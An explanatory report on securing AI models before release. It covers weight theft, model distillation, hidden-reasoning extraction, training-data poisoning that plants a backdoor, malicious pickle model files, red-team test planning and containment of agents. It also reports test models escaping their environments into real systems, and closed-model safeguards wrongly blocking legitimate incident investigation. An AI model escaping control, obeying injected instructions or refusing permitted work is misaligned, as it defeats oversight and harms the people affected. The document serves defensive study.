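# Assessing the security of an AI model before release, and protecting it from extraction and tampering

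## What an attacker can steal from an AI model or change in it

Securing an AI model means preventing people from taking something out of it or changing it without permission. Developers face both threats before and after a model's release. Some attacks are ordinary computer break-ins, such as copying a file from a poorly secured server. Others have no close parallel in older software, because an attacker can learn a good deal of what a model contains by using it as a customer would.

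### How a model is made and delivered

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and puts out text. Programmers write a fairly short program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, but a training procedure sets their values, so programmers don't write the rules that connect input to output. The procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. In symbols, y = f(x; w), where x is the input, w the weights and y the output.

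Most of the expense comes from pre-training, the long first stage of training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. For example, a medical company might use X-ray images, and a chatbot company might use people's ratings of answers.

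Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Other safeguards are outside the weights, including filters that block harmful inputs or outputs and monitoring for suspicious accounts.

A trained model's weights are a set of files, which for the largest models run to terabytes. How the developer handles those files largely determines what an attacker can reach. Many companies keep them on their own machines and let customers send requests through an API (application programming interface). These customers have black-box access, meaning they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos describes such an open-weight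 model as a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

### What there is to lose

Five things in this arrangement are worth protecting: the weights, the model function, the hidden reasoning, the training data and the safeguards.

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the product of its training without paying for it. RAND (2024), a study of weight security by an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, the layout of the network, which contains far less information than the weights and which an engineer can memorise. The thief can then use the model without the company's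 filters or monitoring, and the company has no way to disable the stolen copy.

An attacker who cannot reach the weights w can still try to copy the model function, the mapping from inputs to outputs. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker sends many inputs to the API, records the outputs, and trains another model on the pairs until it answers in much the same way. According to the survey, recovering all the weights is impractical for models with billions of parameters, so the copy has different weights but behaves similarly. That may be enough for a rival to sell a similar product without paying for the research behind it.

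Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is legitimate in itself. For example, developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes. It becomes a problem when someone does it against the owner's terms. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an interest in the matter, the copy may have the original's capabilities without its safety measures. This would harm the public as well as the owner.

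Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several providers hide these steps from customers. This hidden reasoning is valuable to someone trying to copy the model because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. Stealing it could also expose users' data, since a model that works through a company's files may repeat parts of them in its reasoning. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* lists secrets and personal data among the things an attacker could recover.

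The people in the training data often have no contract with the developer and may not know that the model exists. Models memorise some of their training text, especially rare strings such as identity numbers, and can reproduce it when someone prompts them in the right way. An attacker can also learn private information without getting the model to reproduce any text. The software company Red Hat gives the example of a disease registry. An attacker who establishes that a named person's record was in the training set learns of the person's illness without reading the record. The developer may then face a regulator's inquiry or a lawsuit, and the patient cannot make the information private again.

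If the safeguards fail, the model may harm people who have never used it, such as the targets of a cyberattack it helped to prepare. Safeguards are currently the least secure of the five. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time.

Extraction means taking something from a model without permission, and tampering means altering the model, its data or its safeguards. Extraction leaves the model unchanged, so testing the model can't reveal that a copy exists elsewhere. The evidence has to come from access logs or a suspiciously similar product. Tampering changes what is being tested, so a tester who happens to try the right input can find it.

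Attackers combine theft and tampering. Someone who has stolen the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, notes that extraction is often a step towards other attacks. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, are common but don't fit well in either category, because a jailbreak copies nothing by itself and leaves the weights unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues put them in a separate class, misuse.

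### Who attacks, and from where

An attacker's access and knowledge indicate the danger better than the attacker's motive, which an assessor can only guess at. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control (queries, training data, source code, the model itself) and by what they know. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system, while in a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the weights and the defences. Few outsiders know this much, but assessors still run white-box tests to see how a defence holds up in the worst case.

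| Attacker | What they can reach | What they can try |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customer | Inputs and outputs through the API; sometimes a fine-tuning service | Copy the function, draw out hidden reasoning or training records, get past or train away refusals |
| Supplier of data or software | Some of the training data, a ready-made starting model, or a code library | Plant unwanted behaviour or malicious code before the developer's own tests begin |
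| Insider | Weights, training runs, filters or logs, depending on the job | Copy the weights, alter a training run, switch off a safeguard |
| Thief on the network | Whatever a stolen password or an unrepaired software flaw opens | Copy weights or data, swap one model file for another |
| State service | All of the above, plus wiretaps, physical entry and undisclosed software flaws | The same things, with far more money and patience |
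| Anyone, once weights are public | The complete model on their own machine | Remove safeguards, probe for training data without limit, publish altered versions |

Much training text comes from the open web, so a model's suppliers include the people who control those web pages. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what the pages contain. The attacker then supplies data, without a contract or background check, to every developer who later downloads the dataset.

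RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who generally agreed that people inside the organisation are a significant source of risk. They disagreed much more about what the most capable states can do, probably because states disclose so little. One of the few public figures dates from 2011, when American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations, according to press reports that RAND cites.

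Once a model is published, attackers don't need to break in to get it, and the owner can't see what they do with it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to remove their refusals. The figure counts uploads that match the term, so it doesn't show how many distinct models there are or how well the alterations worked, but it suggests that the practice is routine.

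There are serious arguments for open weights. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it.

### An example: the hospital-notes model

In a hypothetical example, a company builds a model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that go home with a patient. It collects two million notes from forty hospitals, downloads an open-weight model, and fine-tunes it on the notes. It also trains the model to refuse questions about identifiable patients. It keeps the weights on rented servers and sells clinics access through an API.

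A transcription contractor at one hospital adds a few hundred notes of his own to the model's training data. Each contains an odd abbreviation and is paired with a summary that leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. The model learns to leave out the allergy when the abbreviation appears and to summarise other notes properly. Planting such examples is called poisoning, and the resulting hidden rule is called a backdoor.

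In the attack on training, the attacker uploads a doctored copy of the starting model under a name one letter different from the real one, and an engineer downloads it by mistake. When the training machine loads the file, code inside it runs and gives the attacker control of the machine. The attacker can then read the notes or interfere with the training.

Suppose a company guards the main copy of its model's weights well, but months ago an engineer put a second copy on a test server for a demonstration and forgot about it. A thief who has bought the engineer's old password on a criminal market can log in and download the weights. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes both exposed passwords and stray, less secure copies.

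Once the model is on sale, one of the clinics is a front for a competitor. Over three months it sends 300,000 made-up cases, saves the summaries, and trains its own model on them. Every request is well formed and paid for. The competitor could also use the account to enter the opening line of a real note and see whether the model supplies the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that this technique has extracted email addresses, phone numbers and locations from language models.

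### Why ordinary software security is not enough

Ordinary precautions would probably have stopped the doctored download and the theft from the test server, and more advanced defenses are of little use without them. RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and only five are specific to AI. The rest are methods security staff have dealt with for decades, such as stolen passwords, bribery, unpatched flaws and break-ins. Red Hat advises extending familiar software practices to datasets and weights, and checking their origin as strictly as a careful company checks the origin of its code.

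The contractor and the front clinic are harder to deal with. An auditor who reads the hospital company's code will find instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but nothing about penicillin. The exception is spread across the weights, where nobody can yet reliably read it. A digital signature can prove that the weights have not changed since the company signed them, but not that they were free of the exception at that point. This leaves testing, which will miss the exception if the tester never types the odd abbreviation.

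The company also cannot rely on proofs of security. Vassilev and colleagues contrast AI with cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. The machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, until a new attack shows otherwise. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model, has a guarantee, but it protects the patients' records and does not stop the front clinic from copying the model.

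Another weakness of language models is that they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. A model may therefore follow a sentence that someone has slipped into a patient's note as if it were an instruction. Well-built databases avoid this weakness by keeping commands separate from the data they act on.

Finally, the front clinic did not have to break in, because access control determines who may use a service and the clinic was a customer in good standing. Each answer gave it another pair of x and f(x; w), and the company could not have withheld those pairs without withholding the product. In a similar real case from July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI's models about 16,000 requests that followed a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.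 OpenAI encrypts that reasoning and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. Some users tried moving a block from one conversation into another and asking the model there to decrypt it. OpenAI said that the attempts did not necessarily succeed, and that nobody had broken the encryption or got into a database.

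## Planning the assessment and deciding whether to release

A company that cannot prove its model is secure has to test it, and someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. Security staff do this with a routine they developed for ordinary software and later adapted to AI. Before running any tests, they list what the company has to protect, work out who might attack it, choose the tests, and agree on what counts as a pass.

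### From an inventory to a decision

The assessors first list the model and everything connected to it. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, a white paper by Grzelak, Olive and Pande on Google's practice, advises companies to record their data, models, controls and systems in one place, along with what each is for and how they depend on one another. For the hospital-notes company, the list would include the two million notes, the starting model, the fine-tuned weights, the scripts that clean the notes, the filters, the API, the logs and the rented servers. The cleaning scripts are easy to forget, but the paper warns that in-house data-preparation tools often lack robust security, and whoever controls such a tool can change what the model learns. An inventory would also have caught the stray copy of the weights on the test server, provided that someone searched the servers instead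 of relying on the engineers' memory.

The company next writes a threat model, a list of the attacks that worry it. Each entry names an asset, an attacker, the attacker's access and the attacker's goal. An entry such as "A customer with an ordinary API account recovers a patient's identity number from the training notes" is specific enough that a tester knows which account to open and what to look for, while "Customers might misuse the model" is too vague to test. Grzelak and colleagues recommend basing these entries partly on threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking similar systems and how. The company should also list the attackers it does not expect to stop, so that the person who approves the release knows it did not try to defend against them. A small medical firm, for example, can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

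The assessors then choose tests for each entry. Some tests have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a downloaded file matches its publisher's digital signature. Others can only yield a rate, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Grzelak and colleagues suggest regaining some certainty by putting a conventional filter around the model that lets through only text in a narrow format, since programmers can check the filter with standard software tests. To test the model itself, companies rely heavily on red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker.

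Testing the parts of a product separately can miss dangers that arise when they are combined. If the hospital model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a patient's note, and the company connects it to an email tool that works perfectly, the two together can send a patient's records to a stranger. Grzelak and colleagues therefore call for hostile tests of the whole product in a realistic simulation. With agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, testers also need to read the steps, because a test that checks only the result can miss mistakes made along the way. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process.

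The company decides what result counts as a pass before anyone runs a test. If people who have spent a year on a product first see that it has a 4% failure rate, they will find reasons to accept it. To make the pass mark usable, the company also specifies what counts as a success for the attacker, how many tries the tester gets, what the tester knows about the defences, and who judges the answers. The judge is often another model, because nobody can read a hundred thousand answers. Grzelak and colleagues consider this worth exploring but note that an attacker may be able to pass hostile text through the tested model to the judge.

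Testers have to test the version that customers will get, with the same weights, standing instructions, filters, tools and settings. They can confirm that the weights are the same by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Engineers often compress a model before release to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed model can behave differently. If someone fine-tunes a model after it passes the tests, the earlier pass is weak evidence about the new version.

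When a model fails a test, engineers repair the fault and testers repeat the old attacks, because a later change can undo a repair. The testers also try new attacks, because engineers often repair a model by training it on the attacks that worked, and the model may learn to recognise little beyond those. It helps to keep some attacks secret from the engineers until the final round.

Finally, the assessors report the remaining risk: which version they tested, what they tried and how often, which attacks still work, and what they didn't test. A named person reads the report and decides whether to release the model. This person needs the authority to delay the launch and preferably shouldn't have a bonus that depends on it. A limited release is usually possible too. The company could start with a few clinics, limit the number of requests or leave out the email tool. Publishing the weights removes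 most of these options, because the company can't recall them. The same remaining risk may therefore be acceptable if the company sells access through an API but too high for an open release.

A short plan for the hospital-notes model might look like this. The numbers are invented, but a real plan needs numbers of this kind.

| Threat | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has doctored the starting model | Compare each file with the publisher's signature and scan it for embedded code | Every file matches; none can run code |
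| A contractor has planted notes | Trace each batch to its source; search for rare strings that change a summary | Every batch traced; no string removes an allergy |
| A customer gets the model to discuss an identifiable patient | Red team with an ordinary account | No success in 300 tries |
| A customer recovers a training record | Enter the openings of fake notes that the company planted among the real ones | The model completes none of 200 planted identity numbers |
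| A rival copies the model function | Send 300,000 made-up cases from a front account | Monitoring raises an alarm within the first 10,000 |
| A thief uses an engineer's old password | Give the red team the password and two weeks | The red team reaches no copy of the weights, and security staff notice the attempt |

The copying and password tests check the company's staff as well as its software. Grzelak and colleagues write that Google's red teams also attack partly to find out whether the people who watch for intruders will notice them. The plan also needs a check on ordinary usefulness, because a model that refuses every request would pass the test of whether it discusses patients.

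### What Google, NIST and OWASP ask for

Grzelak and colleagues focus mainly on how a company organises the work. They describe four teams: one scans for known flaws, one watches for attacks in progress, one studies outside attackers, and a red team carries out attacks of its own. The teams share their findings, so an attack the red team invents soon becomes an automatic scan. Grzelak and colleagues also want records of where each dataset came from and how far the company trusts it. They explicitly leave out risk assessment and risk management, so they explain a good deal about how to find faults but almost nothing about how many are too many. Because they describe their own employer's methods, they also offer no independent evidence of how well those methods work.

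NIST's AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks and known defences. For generative models, it sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, obtain private information or misuse it. It does not prescribe a test procedure or a pass mark, and is probably most useful for checking the threat model. The hospital company's plan, for instance, has no test of availability, so it would not show whether a flood of very long notes could bring the service down on a Monday morning, when the wards are discharging patients.

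The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers, is the closest thing testers have to step-by-step instructions. Its first full version, released in November 2025, contains 32 tests, grouped by whether they concern the application, the model, the infrastructure or the data. Each test includes an objective, example inputs, a description of what a weak system would do, and suggested fixes. Some of the tests cover bias and invented facts, which are outside security in the narrow sense. Developers can also read any public guide, so a model may come to handle the published examples well while failing on close variants.

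A small company could reasonably take its list of threats from NIST, its first tests from OWASP and its division of labour from Google. It would still have to decide for itself how many tries are enough, which is partly a mathematical question.

### How to read an attack success rate

In the hospital company's plan, the red team gets 300 tries at making the model discuss an identifiable patient. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. If all 300 do fail, statisticians conventionally set the 95% upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is about 1%. When n tries all fail and n is large, the limit is close to 3/n.

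So an attack that failed 300 times could still work once in a hundred tries. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per try, that chance is about 10% for ten tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

The company can instead work backwards from the number of tries an attacker gets. Suppose it suspends an account after 100 suspicious requests and wants the attacker to have at most a 5% chance of success before then. Each try may then succeed no more than about 0.05% of the time, and demonstrating this takes about 5,840 clean tries. However many tries the attacker gets, the test needs about 58 clean tries for each one. By this standard, the pass mark of 300 protects against an attacker who gives up after five tries. An attacker who opens ten accounts gets ten times as many tries, so the test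 must be ten times as large.

A success rate therefore means very little without the number of tries. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be a success rate of about 7% per try. A company could truthfully publish either figure, and the 7% would make its safeguards look much stronger.

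When there are only a few successes, the true success rate could also be well above the measured rate. Three successes in 300 tries is a measured rate of 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%. The judge may also make errors. If it recognises only 80% of real successes and finds none in 300 tries, the true rate could still be about 1.25%.

All of this assumes that the tries are independent, which they rarely are. A red team that reports 300 tries may have had ten ideas and written 30 versions of each. If all the versions of an idea work or fail together, the team has in effect made ten tries, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 26%. Most cases will fall between these extremes, so reports should give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of prompts.

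Attackers' tries also depend on each other. An attacker learns from a refusal and changes the next request, so the chance of success may rise from one try to the next. It can also stay at zero. A 1% average might come from one prompt in a hundred that works every time, in which case an attacker who has that prompt succeeds on the first try, while the others keep failing however often they try. The 63% figure is useful as a warning about persistence but not as a forecast.

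The upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, however many tries the testers make. Testers who send 5,840 polite requests in English learn little about requests in Zulu or text hidden in a scanned letter, and nothing about the contractor's abbreviation. No calculation can extend the limit to these other kinds of attack, so the report on remaining risk has to list the kinds that nobody tried.

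### Why tests need containment

A test can do damage, especially when the tester switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to attack something. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have happened. Cybersecurity experts said the test environments lacked adequate technical barriers and outside monitoring.

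The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded on 16 October with ten voluntary practices, published in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The NSA handles electronic intelligence, CISA protects civilian networks, and "super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The agencies recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires and running it on machines that nobody uses again. It should be able to connect only to a short list of approved addresses and, where possible, through a gateway that staff monitor. Testers should look particularly for ways the agent could copy its own weights or run itself unobserved. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup, even on obscure servers.

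The Vanguard USA summarises the later practices, which deal with what happens when these barriers fail. Testers should place decoys, called canaries, in the environment to reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits, and should attack their own monitors to check that they work. A written policy should specify when to shut down a test, including when the monitoring itself stops. After a shutdown, staff should keep the weights and the test environment for investigators, and check every barrier before restarting. Senior leaders, rather than the engineer on duty, must decide whether the level of risk is acceptable before a run starts or resumes.

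The agencies' warning against relying solely on AI to monitor AI may be the hardest recommendation to follow. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies did almost exactly this because their tests produced too much data for people to read. Hiring more readers will not close a gap of that size. It seems more promising to reduce the need for monitoring, for example by running tests without a network connection.

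The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a hidden instruction or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat either as the primary cause of a control incident. A company that followed all of these practices would still need an ordinary plan for dealing with intruders.

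For the hospital-notes model, containment is fairly simple as long as the model only drafts text for a doctor to read. The testers can use made-up patients and a copy of the service that isn't connected to a real ward. If the company hires outside testers, having them work on the company's machines is safer than giving them the weights, because a copy on the testers' server could also be stolen.

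### What governments test and what the law demands

Governments also examine models, but often to measure what a model could do to others, such as whether it could break into a bank. These capability tests differ from protection tests, which measure how well the model itself withstands theft, tampering and leaks. The hospital model could be bad at hacking, which would reassure a capability tester, and still reveal patients' names to anyone who asked in the right way. Capability still affects how much protection a model needs, because one that could do great harm must be better protected against thieves.

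The US government's main programme tests capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that its section on the programme does not authorise compulsory licences or permits.

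The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, wrote that the tests assess models' offensive hacking ability and that talks on the next steps were under way. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

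There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them, but secrecy about the threshold is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. Adding them would take time and resources, but Liu considers this manageable.

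The civilian side of US testing is small. CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that co-wrote the October practices, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Buyers have therefore lost a source of outside results to compare with a company's own. Two former officials also said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politics will influence the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

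In December, six large companies agreed, under a voluntary accord with the administration, to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. But the companies choose the auditors. The Associated Press notes, about outside evaluation firms in general, that companies can restrict an evaluator's access or do without its evaluations.

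Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience and money, but it also relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. It tests both what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

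The weakness of that arrangement became clear in September, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In October, the White House reversed its position after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied it, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. Narayan then said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not name all of them, and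 that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

British MPs want to replace this goodwill with law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee calls for a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. This regulator could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The government's announcement of 1 December was more modest. In 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, it promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion, and offered its expertise to companies for independent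 evaluations.

The European Union does impose legal duties to protect the model itself. Article 15 of its AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices and tools for selecting job applicants. Providers must build these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The hospital company would come under this article if its product counted as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. The duty does not apply yet, because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

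Article 55 already applies, but to a different group, the providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the physical equipment it runs on. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

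Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside criminals, and report to the Commission's AI Office on a model's risks and how they handle them. The security commitment ends once the company publishes the weights. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, on the reasoning that a thief could already download anything dangerous he would gain by stealing it. This exemption makes sense for public safety but does not protect the hospital's patients, whose records could be in the weights however weak the model is.

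From 2028, Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to undergo audits. How much the audits add will depend on whether auditors can attack the models themselves or only read the companies' reports of their own tests. An auditor who only reads the reports can confirm that a company followed its plan, but can't tell whether 300 reported attempts were really only ten.

Since August 2023, interim measures in China have required providers of generative services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment before offering them to the public, and to register their algorithms. A 2024 technical document, since replaced by a national standard, set pass marks for the assessment. Assessors had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample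 of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

Most of these tests concern forbidden content, including political content, and show little about whether someone could steal the model or extract its training data. Still, the Chinese authorities published their pass marks, and the limit on refusing harmless questions prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. A model that meets the 95% mark can still answer one forbidden question in 20. At that rate, a user who makes 14 independent tries has a better than even chance of getting an answer.

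## Checking the model file and its suppliers

Before the hospital company can run most of its planned tests, an engineer has to open the model it downloaded. If the file is doctored, like the one in the earlier example, just opening it can give an attacker control of the machine. The company therefore needs to check the file first, along with the people and tools that produced it.

### How a model file can run code

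A model in a computer's memory is a structure of tables, names and settings. To share it, an engineer writes the structure to a file, and the next user's machine rebuilds it. Python, the main programming language for AI models, has a built-in tool for this called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the structure, which Python carries out in order.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why two of these instructions are especially useful to an attacker. One fetches a Python function by name, and the other calls it with arguments from the file. In a legitimate file, the function might read a block of weights into a table. An attacker can instead name os.system, which passes a command to the operating system, and supply any command. Python runs the command while loading the file, with the same permissions as the program that opened it. Programmers have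 known about this danger since at least 2011.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this problem. According to Grzelak and colleagues, its designers limited it to weights and metadata (a description of the weights) so that loading a file can't run code. The user's own software supplies the instructions for the calculations. GGUF, a popular format for running language models, also holds only data. Other formats remove only some of the risk. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for example, has no pickle instructions but allows operations that an attacker could use to read files or open a network connection. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world cases.

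Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. (A repository is the folder where a publisher keeps a model's files.) *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Publishers of new models have probably moved away from pickle, but many older models still use it. Even among the new models, a pickle file from OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month.

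Users who need a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which calls only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, now does this by default. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's loader blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their own models will load. PickleBall, the researchers' alternative, creates a separate approved list from each library's source code. It blocked all the malicious files and 51 of the harmless ones. The researchers don't rule out that an attacker could combine approved functions into something harmful.

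### What file scanners catch

A scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it. Most scanners search the pickle instructions for the names of dangerous functions, or for names missing from an approved list. An attacker can get around a list of dangerous names by using an unlisted function that does the same thing, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't unpack.

Ali and Case (2026) ran the most extensive recent test, described in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their tool, ModelShield, runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system, such as reading a password file and then sending data to an outside address. They ran it on 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They then tested four existing scanners on the same 41 models and on 252 harmless ones.

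| Scanner | Malicious models caught, of 41 | Harmless models wrongly flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 91 |

One of the 41 was presented as a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was only 10 kilobytes. The file contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. The model had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

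The percentages in the table are shares of what ModelShield found, so they leave out anything it missed. To look for missed attacks, Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565 models, but only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had already caught five of them. A company that relied on the scanners would have had about 70 false alarms for every malicious model, and its engineers would probably soon have stopped reading the alerts.

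ModelShield can also detect only what a model does while it is being monitored. It caught 47 of the 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. Many of the others were demonstrations that only printed a message, so missing them matters little, but four contained Windows attacks that did nothing on the Linux test machine. A real attacker could write code that runs only on a particular machine or after a particular input.

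Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious ones look like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in the researchers' own test set and wrongly flagged about seven of 959 harmless ones. With a cheaper language model, it missed 24 of the 92. Ali and Case report that Fickling caught only two of the 84 older malicious files, while Qin and colleagues, using largely the same files, report that it missed almost none. This gap suggests that a scanner's results depend heavily on how the tester sets it up.

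Scanners have security flaws too. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three critical flaws that let malicious files get past PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses. According to The Hacker News (2025), PickleScan's developers learned of the flaws on 29 June and released a fix on 9 September. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a simpler failure, in which Hugging Face labelled malicious test files "Safe" although none of its scanners could read their format.

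A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe. The hospital company would be safer accepting only safetensors files. If the model it wants is available only as a pickle file, an engineer can open the file with a restricted loader on an isolated machine that holds no patient notes or passwords, then save the weights as safetensors.

### The other suppliers

Even if the model's file format is safe, the company's other suppliers can still put it at risk. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and warns that a fault in any of them can spread to the rest.

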